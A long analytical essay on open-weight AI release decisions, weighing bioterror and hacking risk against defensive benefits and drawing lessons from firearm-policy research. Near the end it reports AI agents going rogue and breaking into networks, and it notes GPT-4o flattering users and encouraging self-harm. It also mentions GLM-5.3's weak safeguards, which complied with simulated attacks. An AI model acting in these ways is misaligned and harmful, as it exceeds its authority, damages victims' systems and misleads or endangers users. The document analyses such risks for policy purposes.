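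Multiplying the probabilities of steps is also misleading if the steps are related. Suppose 10 percent of people would succeed at each of two steps. If success at one had nothing to do with success at the other, 1 percent would succeed at both, but if the same people succeeded at each, 10 percent would. Righetti used his judgement to adjust for this. People may also be more willing to try something that has become easier. In his model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 if science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if the share who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

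A step-by-step model covers only the routes to disaster that its author has thought of, so Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound for the total biological risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes combining written scenarios with estimates of losses, repeats an earlier warning that the routes are especially hard to list when an AI is very capable, because it may find new ones.

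Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his model and arrived at similar medians, with 8,000 deaths instead of his 14,000. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement supports his estimate less than independent estimates would. His estimate is also not independent of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because he used the survey for several of his inputs.

### Counting near misses

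Failed and abandoned plots are more common than successful ones, so they provide at least some data. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. From these and other case studies, Righetti judged that about two people in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic virus if they had been able to make one. If he had judged that number to be four, the rate estimated this way would have doubled.

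Many plots never become public. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so an average over quiet decades can be badly wrong for the next decade.

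Researchers can at least write down what they expect an attack to look like. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors (Belfer Center, October 2026), makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Investigators could check these predictions after a single attack, but until then the predictions provide no estimate of how likely one is.

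## Combining harms and benefits into a decision

A developer deciding whether to publish a model may have to weigh a small chance of a pandemic and the thefts criminals would commit with the model against the thefts defenders would prevent with it. Economists usually convert such effects into money and subtract the harms from the benefits. The example below does this for an imaginary model, and all its numbers are invented except the value of a life.

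### A ledger for an imaginary release

If the developer doesn't publish the weights today, a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months. Publishing today therefore gives attackers and defenders access six months earlier.

| Effect of early access | Per month | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra losses from attacks | $0.5–4 billion | $3–24 billion |
| Losses that defenders prevent | $0.3–3 billion | $1.8–18 billion |

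If attackers gain little and defenders gain a lot, the net harm is $3 billion − $18 billion = −$15 billion, which is a net benefit. In the opposite case, the net harm is $24 billion − $1.8 billion = $22.2 billion.

These extremes pair the best case for one side with the worst case for the other, but a more capable model would probably help both sides. If both numbers are at the bottom of their ranges, the release does $1.2 billion of net harm, and if both are at the top, it does $6 billion. An analyst who thinks the two numbers rise and fall together would therefore estimate a moderate net harm at either end.

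The harms may also include a pandemic that would kill 30 million people. If early access adds 0.1 percentage points to its yearly probability, roughly Greenblatt's figure, the expected toll over six months is 30 million × 0.001 × 0.5 = 15,000 deaths. If it adds 0.001 percentage points, the expected toll is 150 deaths.

To put deaths and thefts in the same unit, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $107 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10.7 million to prevent one expected death. Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig cite $10.7 million as the average in an American study of gun injuries (*Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States*, 2025). At that value, 15,000 deaths cost about $160 billion and 150 deaths cost $1.6 billion.

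At the higher probability, the release causes a net harm of $145 billion to $183 billion, whatever happens in computer security. At the lower one, the result ranges from a net benefit of $13.4 billion to a net harm of $23.8 billion. This probability, which nobody can measure, can therefore determine whether the release is a net harm or a net benefit.

The ledger leaves out the pandemic's economic damage and any help the model might give to vaccine researchers. It also uses an American figure for the value of a life. People with lower incomes would pay less to avoid the same risk because they have less money, so many people would refuse to give poorer people's deaths less weight.

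### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows the value of an input, an analyst can calculate the value at which the net effect would be zero and ask whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. In the best case for computer security, the release saves $15 billion, which equals the cost of about 1,400 deaths. Early access would cause that many expected deaths if it raised the yearly probability of the pandemic by about 0.009 percentage points, or one chance in 10,700. Anyone who thinks the true increase is larger should oppose the release, even under the most favourable assumptions about defenders.

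That judgement is easier than choosing an exact probability. Greenblatt's figure is more than ten times the break-even value, so someone who thought it was five times too high would still reach the same decision.

The same method applies to the value of a life. At 15,000 expected deaths, the release breaks even in the best case only if a life is valued at $1 million. Someone who thinks $10.7 million is too high would have to cut it by more than 90 percent to change the conclusion.

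### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the inputs to see which ones matter. Suppose the central estimates are $1.5 billion a month in extra losses, $2 billion a month in prevented losses and an extra pandemic probability of 0.001 percent a year. The release then has a net benefit of $1.4 billion. In the table, only one input changes at a time, and negative numbers are benefits.

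| Input | Range | Net effect at the low end | Net effect at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attack losses per month | $0.5–4 billion | −$7.4 billion | +$13.6 billion |
| Losses prevented per month | $0.3–3 billion | +$8.8 billion | −$7.4 billion |
| Extra yearly pandemic probability | 0.001–0.1% | −$1.4 billion | +$157.5 billion |
| Value of a life | $4–16 million | −$2.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
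| Months of early access | 3–12 | −$0.7 billion | −$2.8 billion |

The length of early access changes the size of the result but not its sign, because the example assumes every effect continues at a steady monthly rate. If defenders needed two months to start using the model, the length of early access could also change the sign.

The value of a life seems unimportant in the table only because the pandemic probability is low in that row. If the probability were 0.1 percent, raising the value of a life from $4 million to $16 million would raise the cost of the expected deaths from $60 billion to $240 billion. Changing one input at a time hides these combined effects, so it is better to vary all the inputs together as well.

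*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) combines harms and benefits in a more detailed model. It compares four policies: a closed service, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, the closed service in 18.3 percent, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

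Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data, so these figures should not be read as probabilities. When he narrowed the ranges, the closed service won in 7.7 percent of combinations, and when he widened them it won in 32.3 percent. A supporter or opponent of open release could get a percentage they liked better by choosing different ranges. The analysis is more useful for showing which inputs moved the ranking. The closed service won in 2.5 percent of combinations when misuse by casual attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when that misuse was in the highest quarter.

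### The value of information

More research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If the developer already knew that the probability of a pandemic was 0.1 percent, a study of break-ins would have no value for this decision, because no result could justify the release.

Suppose instead that the central estimates for computer security are right, so the release saves $3 billion, not counting pandemic risk. The developer thinks the release has a 95 percent chance of raising the probability of a pandemic by 0.001 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of raising it by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cost of the added pandemic risk is then 0.95 × $1.6 billion + 0.05 × $160.5 billion = $9.5 billion. Releasing the model would do an expected $6.5 billion of net harm, so the developer should hold it back.

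A perfect study would have a 95 percent chance of finding the low probability. The developer could then publish and save $1.4 billion ($3 billion − $1.6 billion), so the study is worth 0.95 × $1.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion. If it took three months, half the period of early access would be over before the developer could act, and the study would be worth about $0.7 billion.

Real studies make mistakes, and a modest improvement in accuracy can make a study far more valuable. Suppose a laboratory trial flags 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 5 percent to 1.2 percent, but publishing it would still cause an expected net harm of $0.4 billion. The developer would hold the model back whatever the result, so the trial is worthless for this decision. If the trial instead flagged 95 percent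 of dangerous models, a pass would lower the chance to 0.3 percent. The developer could then publish, and the trial would be worth about $0.8 billion.

### What firearm studies did about unlike goods

Firearm researchers have tried two main ways of estimating the cost of violence in dollars. A cost-of-injury study adds up medical bills, lost earnings and a value for each life lost. The economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig prefer to ask what people would pay for less violence, because fear also affects people who are never shot. They may move house, avoid certain streets or worry about their children.

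In a 1998 survey, Cook and Ludwig asked people how they would vote on a programme that would cut gun violence by 30 percent and raise their taxes by a randomly chosen amount between $50 and $200. They used the answers to value the reduction at $24 billion a year and scaled this up to $80 billion for ending gun violence altogether, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Economic Approach to Evaluating Gun Control Policies* (2018).

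Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise with 660 people in 2022. Households would pay an average of $744 a year for a 20 percent reduction, or $97.6 billion nationally. A recent cost-of-injury study implied about half as much. Households asked about a 40 percent reduction would pay an average of only $891. Doubling the reduction raised the amount by just 20 percent, which is a good reason to distrust the earlier step from 30 percent to 100 percent. The typical household would also pay only $364 for the 20 percent reduction, so voters would reject a $744 tax even though its total benefits would equal its total costs.

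Kopel and Blackman (2001), in *$100 Billion Mistake*, attacked the book based on the first survey. (Blackman worked for the National Rifle Association, though both wrote in their own names.) They objected that people who have just answered questions about gun violence will offer hypothetical money to reduce it. The 2022 survey also began with such questions, although it reminded people of their budgets. Kopel and Blackman also said that willingness to pay varied much less between communities than violence did, and concluded that people's answers reflected fear stirred up by the news. Cook and Ludwig count fear as a real cost, and someone who pays higher rent to escape a tiny danger has lost money. But if the fear comes from the news, a policy that reduces violence may not reduce the fear.

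Their strongest objection is that the book counted the costs of gun violence but not the benefits of gun ownership, such as self-defence and hunting. Many gun owners would pay to stop a law that restricted them. The 2022 analysis assumes everyone places a positive value on less gun violence, which is reasonable for the violence itself but not for every law that might reduce it. The $97.6 billion therefore omits any losses a particular gun law would impose on gun owners.

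Cook and Ludwig had also estimated that each additional gun-owning household imposes a cost on society, through homicide, of $100 to $1,800 a year (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the social cost of gun ownership?*, 2012). If a household values its gun at $500 a year, for recreation and a feeling of security, its gun ownership could be a net benefit or a net cost, depending on where in that range the true cost falls. Other economists disputed the estimate. Cook and Ludwig (2019) replied in *The social costs of gun ownership* that their measure of gun ownership, the share of suicides that involve a gun, was imperfect but the best available.

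Constitutional rights fit even less well into a cost-benefit analysis. Someone who believes in a right to carry a gun does not think it lapses when its costs exceed its benefits. In its 2022 decision on carry permits, the Supreme Court told judges to compare gun laws with the country's historical tradition instead of weighing costs against benefits. Cost-benefit studies therefore cannot determine which gun laws are permissible, though they can help legislators choose among those that are.

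### Research, privacy, competition and power

Open weights also bring benefits that are missing from the tally, some of them partly measurable. The extra amount a hospital will pay to keep patient records on its own machines indicates how much it values privacy, and lower prices for AI services show some of the value of competition. But competition also moves money between companies, and those transfers should not count as benefits. The same goes for national advantage. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising American open models would cede leadership in them to other countries, but in a worldwide tally the other countries' gain would offset America's loss.

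The monetary value of research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance which experiment will matter. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits of open-weight models, so they turned to related fields. One study estimated that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union, and another that open-source software would add about 2.2 percent to national incomes in the long run. Neither figure helps much in estimating the value of getting access to one model six months earlier.

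Preventing a concentration of power may be the hardest of all to value. Like the pandemic, it involves a small change in the probability of something very bad, and avoiding that outcome has no market price.

An analyst can report the dollar value that a decision implies for such benefits instead of estimating it directly. In the example with a 5 percent chance of danger, publishing does an expected $6.5 billion of net harm. A developer who publishes anyway is implicitly judging that six months of earlier research, privacy, competition and dispersed power are together worth more than that. People can debate whether that judgment is plausible without agreeing on a dollar value for each benefit.

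Tse and colleagues avoid putting a monetary value on harms and benefits by sorting models into zones according to risk. Developers would publish models in the green zone, restrict or stage access to those in the yellow zone and suspend the release of those in the red zone. This is easier to apply than a tally of harms and benefits, but the boundaries between zones still imply a trade-off between the two. Tse and colleagues accept that people with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

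### Why waiting can have value

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company returned to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have reversed an update this way with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

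The difference affects when to act. Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of producing a net benefit of $2 billion a year and a 40 percent chance of producing a net harm of the same size. After one year, everyone will know which outcome occurred. The table gives the expected benefit over ten years.

| | Act now | Wait a year, then act only if it is beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| A law that legislators can repeal | $11.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
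| Weights that nobody can recall | $4 billion | $10.8 billion |

Legislators can repeal the law after a bad first year, so they should pass it at once, but the developer should wait because publishing now risks ten bad years. Publishing has a positive expected benefit, but waiting is worth $6.8 billion more because of its option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open.

The calculation assumes that the developer learns something while it waits. It may learn very little if the weights sit unused on its servers, but it could offer the model as a closed service and watch how people use it. Waiting also has little value if a rival will soon publish the same capability, as in the ledger. Irreversibility therefore matters most for a model well ahead of anything else people can download.

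The UK's AI Security Institute has called the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder. Copies of a released model do persist, but the harm they add may fade as defenders repair the flaws and criminals move to better models. Delaying a release can also do irreversible damage, since a hospital cannot take back patient records stolen while it waited for a better defensive tool. Legislators cannot always undo a gun law either, and since 2022 states with right-to-carry laws have been unable to return to the strictest permit rules.

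### Comparing the release options

The next table applies the central security estimates to seven options. One column uses the 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and the other uses a known extra pandemic probability of 0.001 percent. Selected defenders prevent 60 percent as much harm as all defenders would, and removing virology from the training data cuts the pandemic risk by two thirds. Negative numbers are benefits compared with doing nothing until the rival publishes.

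| Option | 5% chance of danger | Known low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | +$6.5 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| Publish after three months | +$3.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Selected defenders for three months, then publish | −$0.3 billion | −$4.3 billion |
| Selected defenders only, for six months | −$7.2 billion | −$7.2 billion |
| Publish now without virology data | +$0.2 billion | −$2.5 billion |
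| Remove virology data, selected defenders for three months, then publish | −$3.5 billion | −$4.8 billion |

The best argument against publishing a model immediately is that this gives it to casual attackers who have no other way to get it, and a developer that misjudged the danger cannot correct the mistake. Safeguards may still deter some casual attackers. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove safeguards but many casual ones won't, so even removable safeguards can be worth including if they don't obstruct defenders too much.

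Delaying release does not by itself make anyone's computers more secure. In the example, each month of delay spares victims $1.5 billion in losses from attacks but leaves defenders with $2 billion in losses they could have prevented. Commey adds that the most dangerous attackers may not have to wait. A state agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, buy resold access or use a foreign model, while a small company's security team may have none of these options. Delay could then hold back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. This argument is weaker for casual attackers, who also have few substitutes.

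Giving selected defenders the model first looks better in the table, but it works only if they finish their repairs before attackers get an equivalent. Commey gives a formula for the probability of this:

probability = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 and 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. At these rates, a two-week head start, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, would succeed 9 percent of the time, a six-month head start 60 percent, and even an unlimited one only 72 percent. The length of a head start is therefore a poor measure of the protection it gives, although defenders can patch some flaws much faster than these rates assume.

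Selecting some defenders also means leaving others out. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) distinguishes well-placed "keystone" defenders from critical organisations with weak security, which may need the most help to use a model at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, a lack of infrastructure or another government's export decision can cut off a whole country's defenders while its attackers use frontier models. If the selected group could prevent only 10 percent as much harm as all defenders could, the six-month option would save $1.2 billion, slightly less than publishing a model known to be low-risk would.

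Developers can reach more defenders without publishing a model. Z.ai offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with one of its models, according to Axios. Commey suggests giving vetted emergency teams either a private copy of a model or access to a special mode of a closed service that accepts real attack code. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after the July 2026 break-in, but either of Commey's options could have replaced it if the team had arranged access before the attack.

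Removing hazardous training data works best when defenders don't need the removed knowledge. Developers can filter out much of virology with little loss to programmers. Tse and colleagues report that filtered models resist later retraining far better than models patched after training. But a filtered model can still use a textbook that someone gives it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

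Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need the same skills. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking. If the filtering reduced attacks and repairs by the same percentage, it would shrink the release's net effect without changing its sign, so a beneficial release would become less beneficial.

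Even after filtering, the biological risk may be too large. If the extra pandemic probability were 0.1 percent, filtering would have to remove 98 percent of it before the $3 billion saved in computer security outweighed the remaining pandemic risk. At a 5 percent chance of danger, combining filtering with a head start for defenders saves $3.5 billion, which is $3.7 billion less than keeping the model with selected defenders for the whole six months. A developer who publishes after three months must therefore believe that the extra three months of open access are worth at least $3.7 billion in research, privacy, competition and less concentrated power.

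## Judging evidence produced by interested parties

Many of the numbers used to estimate net harm or benefit come from parties with a stake in the result. Anthropic, which sells closed models, measured how easily users can defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards. Z.ai, which publishes open models, counted the flaws it had reported. Firearm research has had this problem for longer, and interested parties have also influenced which studies were done.

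### Money and records

In the early 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded gun research, including Kellermann's study of homicide in the home. The National Rifle Association regarded much of this work as advocacy. In 1996 Congress cut the CDC's budget by the amount the agency had been spending on gun research and passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred it from funding work that promoted gun control.

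The amendment did not forbid research. But Andrew Morral, who led RAND's project, told Arnold Ventures in 2020 that because the CDC did not think it had been funding advocacy, people feared that any study of guns might now count as advocacy. Congress did not set aside money specifically for gun research again until December 2019. The lack of dedicated funding probably affected methods as well as the number of studies, because an economist can run regressions on free crime statistics without a grant, but interviewing hundreds of bereaved families requires one.

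Research grew again after that. RAND's second review, in 2020, included 123 studies, nearly twice as many as the first, partly because it covered more policies. By the review's third edition, about 100 funded projects were under way, according to Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes*. Federal support remains insecure because Congress has to renew it every year. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many staff at the CDC's injury centre, which manages the agency's share of this research, and proposed closing the centre in its 2026 budget.

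Congress has restricted data too. When police recover a gun after a crime, a federal bureau can trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. Since 2003, the Tiahrt amendments have largely stopped the bureau from giving these records to anyone outside law enforcement. Researchers who want to know where criminals get their guns therefore depend on police departments that choose to share their own records. The federal government also stopped asking people in every state whether they had a gun at home, so RAND had to produce its own estimates of gun ownership.

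### Lott's lost survey

In *More Guns, Less Crime*, Lott wrote that 98 percent of people who use a gun defensively only have to show it. According to Capitalism Magazine's *The Other Lott Controversy* (2003), he first attributed this figure to "national surveys" and, in the second edition, to a survey of his own. In between, he credited Kleck, but Slate pointed out that Kleck's research did not show this. In Kleck and Gertz's survey, 24 percent of the defenders had fired their guns.

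Lott said he had surveyed 2,424 people by telephone in 1997 and lost the data in a computer crash. James Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern University, volunteered to look for evidence that the survey had taken place. He expected this to be simple, but Lott could not name the students who had helped with the survey, according to Reason's *More Guns, Less Surveys*.

Lott replied in the Star Tribune (2017) that his hard disk had failed on 3 July 1997, that people who took the survey had come forward, and that he had provided tax returns showing payments to research assistants. He also told the Chicago Maroon that the dispute concerned one number in one sentence, and that he had repeated the survey in 2002 and shared the new data. According to Sanchez, Lott's co-author David Mustard was certain that Lott had talked about such a survey in late 1996, and fairly confident that Lott had later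 told him it was done. Sanchez (2003) also reported in *Lott IV* that Lindgren spoke to one person who remembered taking the survey, and that Lindgren found the account credible.

Lott therefore probably did conduct a survey, but nobody can check what it found. Even with the data, the 98 percent would have been a weak estimate. If people reported defensive uses at Kleck and Gertz's rate of about 1.3 percent, only about 32 of the 2,424 respondents had used a gun defensively. If one of those 32 had needed to do more than show the gun, the true share who needed to do so could be as high as 16 percent.

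The loss of Lott's original data on right-to-carry laws did much less damage. His crime figures came from the FBI's published reports, so he could rebuild the data set that the National Academies committee tested.

Lindgren had earlier helped expose false claims in *Arming America*, a history by Michael Bellesiles that supporters of gun control had welcomed. Bellesiles admitted errors but denied fabricating evidence. Lindgren's judgement of either author is more credible because he checked both.

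### English's briefs and RAND's funders

In 2021 English, whose survey produced the estimate of 1.67 million defensive gun uses a year, filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to rule for the gun owners in the carry-permit case that it decided in 2022. He filed it with the Center for Human Liberty, a non-profit that promotes constitutional rights, and relied heavily on his own research. A reader might suspect that he did the research to help win the case. English described himself as a scholar who wanted the Court to understand the evidence accurately. He also stated that only he and the centre had paid for the brief, but that statement does not cover who paid for the research.

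English's arguments can be judged without settling his motives. He objected that Donohue's group treated a carry law as either on or off, although the number of permits grows over many years. The criticism is reasonable, but the permit counts he used instead have their own weakness, since people may apply for permits because crime is rising. He found no significant effect on murder or violent crime, so his results also don't support the benefits Lott had claimed for the laws.

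Other parts of the brief are weaker. English noted that states without right-to-carry laws had more violent crime in every year from 1977 to 2014. That doesn't show that the laws help, and violent crime fell much further over those years in the states that never adopted one. He also cited RAND's finding that the evidence on carry laws and homicide was inconclusive. This was accurate in 2021, but two years later RAND gave its top rating to the conclusion that these laws increase homicide.

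Money from supporters of gun control raises similar suspicions. Michael Bloomberg, who founded the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, is also a major donor to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, where researchers study gun violence. RAND paid to start its gun project, but Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that seeks changes in criminal justice, has funded it since June 2018. A sceptic could point out that RAND later raised its rating of the evidence against carry laws.

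Morral answers that outside experts review RAND's work, people with different views on guns comment on it, and his team registers its plans before starting. RAND's other ratings are a further check. In the first edition that Arnold Ventures funded, RAND lowered its rating of the evidence that keeping guns from people with mental illness reduces suicide, and called the evidence on background checks and suicide inconclusive. Someone trying to please supporters of gun control would have had little reason to do either.

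### Do opposed experts want different things?

If experts disagree because they value different things, better studies won't resolve their disagreement. In *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, Smart, Morral and Schell (2021) tested whether experts disagree for this reason, using surveys from 2016 and 2020. They asked 173 researchers, advocates and congressional staff how 19 policies would affect ten outcomes, including gun deaths, hunting, privacy and the right to bear arms, and how good each policy was overall.

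Judging by their answers, 26 of the experts favoured permissive laws and 147 favoured restrictive ones. The sample was not representative, so these numbers do not show which view is more common among experts. The table gives each group's median answers to some of the factual questions.

| Question | Permissive group | Restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a gun buyer's own risk of homicide | −25% | +10% |
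| Change in the risk to the buyer's spouse or partner | −15% | +21% |
| Extra killings by other means if a law prevents 100 gun homicides | 25 | 2 |
| Extra suicides by other means if a law prevents 100 gun suicides | 50 | 4 |

A law that prevented 100 gun suicides would therefore save 50 lives by the first group's reckoning and 96 by the second's.

The researchers then tried to predict each expert's overall rating of a policy from the effects the expert expected. Much the same formula worked for both groups, whereas each would have needed its own if one group had cared more about gun rights and the other more about deaths. Both cared most about reducing gun suicides and homicides, and differences in expected effects explained almost all of their disagreement over policies.

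Smart and colleagues caution that experts may adjust their forecasts to fit the policies they already like. Their method may also hide some differences in values. The permissive and restrictive groups made fairly similar forecasts about how gun taxes and limits on purchases would affect deaths, crime and sales, but the permissive group saw a moderate or major threat to privacy and the right to bear arms, while the restrictive group saw none. Smart and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about effects, although whether a tax threatens a right depends partly on what someone thinks the right includes.

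A similar survey about open models could ask both sides how many break-ins a release would cause and prevent, and then whether they would allow it. If their forecasts matched but they still disagreed about the release, more uplift trials would not resolve their disagreement.

### Who gains from findings about AI

Anthropic was describing a competitor's model when it reported that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that both sides of the dispute have a lot of money at stake. Rules against open models would remove cheaper rivals to Claude. Z.ai and Moonshot would lose from such rules, and so might Nvidia, which can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. Hugging Face's experience after the July break-in is a leading example of why defenders need open models, but hosting those models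 is also its business.

Commercial interest does not explain everything these companies say. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". The warning covers Anthropic's own products as well as its rivals', though companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Pazzanese also reports that AI agents belonging to four large developers, including Anthropic, went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of company and government networks. A closed developer that compares open and closed models has an interest in leaving out such incidents.

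Outsiders often cannot check a company's findings because the company holds the evidence. Only the developer of a closed model has the full record of how people use it, and the developer may withhold that record to protect customers or trade secrets. Other evidence is dangerous to share. OpenAI could let everyone check its worst-case tests by publishing the version of gpt-oss that it trained to help create biological threats, but then criminals would have that version too. Both reasons can be genuine, but a company can also use them to withhold embarrassing results.

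### How much an interest should count

Suppose a closed developer would publish an alarming report about an open rival 90 percent of the time if the rival's model were dangerous and 45 percent of the time if it were not. A reader who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance of danger at 67 percent after seeing the report. Suppose an evaluator with nothing to gain would also report real danger 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm only 9 percent of the time. The reader should put the chance of danger at 91 percent after seeing the evaluator's report alone, and at 95 percent after seeing both, provided the two did not share a mistake. Dismissing the developer's report because of its interest would discard useful evidence, leaving a reader who had seen nothing else at 50 percent.

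A stake in the result can also affect how hard people look for mistakes. In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 seemed worse at hacking than its predecessor, until the testers found that their software had kept the model from submitting most of its answers. A company that wanted the model to look harmless would have had less reason to check the logs for such an error.

Independent evaluators largely support Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3. CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI all rated it the best at hacking of the open models they had tested. It refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks, which fits Anthropic's finding that the model's safeguards were weak. CAISI has no model to sell, but it belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead in AI, so agreement from Japan's institute and from private testers adds some credibility.

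Grades from outside evaluators give less support to a general claim that closed developers are safer. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers on public tests of how their models handle harmful requests. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B+, and OpenAI got a B. But Z.ai's C+ matched xAI's and beat Google's C, although Google keeps its strongest models closed. The lowest grades went to Meta (D+), DeepSeek (D) and Mistral (F+), all of which have published open weights.

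These evaluators' agreement supports Anthropic's account of what GLM-5.3 can do. But none of them measured whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, so their results don't settle whether Amodei is right in his broader doubt that wide access favours defenders.

### Remedies

Researchers can register their analysis plan before they see any results, which, as Morral explains, lets anyone see where they departed from it. Hong's team registered its plan for its laboratory trial, so readers know that the more favourable pooled estimate came from an analysis the team chose later. A company testing a rival's model could publish its tasks, the number of attempts and the baseline in advance, and report every result. Registration makes it harder to run ten tests and publish only the three most alarming, but it does not improve a bad plan.

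Sharing data lets opponents look for errors that the original researchers missed, as Donohue's group did with Moody and Marvell's coding of state laws. If publishing the data would be dangerous, a developer can show them to a few vetted evaluators, who publish whether they got the same result. The developer should not choose these evaluators alone, and they need to be free to publish results the developer dislikes.

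Opponents can also design a study together. Everytown and the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, both reviewed the questionnaire for RAND's expert survey. Anthropic and Z.ai could agree on a set of tasks and a control group, state which result would count against each of them, and let a third party run the test. Outsiders should help choose the question, because the two companies might otherwise settle on one so narrow that neither has much to lose.

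Finally, each side can make predictions with a date and a threshold. The warnings that Lambert tried to test against events had neither. Suppose an opponent of open release gives a 70 percent chance that break-ins on a fixed set of servers will double within six months of a release, and a supporter gives 20 percent. One way to score them is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if break-ins double and 0 if they don't, so a lower score is better. If break-ins double, the opponent scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the supporter 0.8² = 0.64. If they don't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.04. One good score could be luck, but scores on 20 forecasts would show whose judgement deserves more trust.

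The Belfer Center's nine predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack are an example of forecasts that can be proved wrong. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The thresholds come from definitions in AI laws, so the authors cannot change them afterwards to suit the outcome.

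Casper also expects that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction is hard to disprove, because any closed model that helped terrorists would seem poorly safeguarded in hindsight. Naming a test and a pass mark now could fix this. For example, a closed model could count as poorly safeguarded only if its developer had a grade below B on the public dashboard before the attack.
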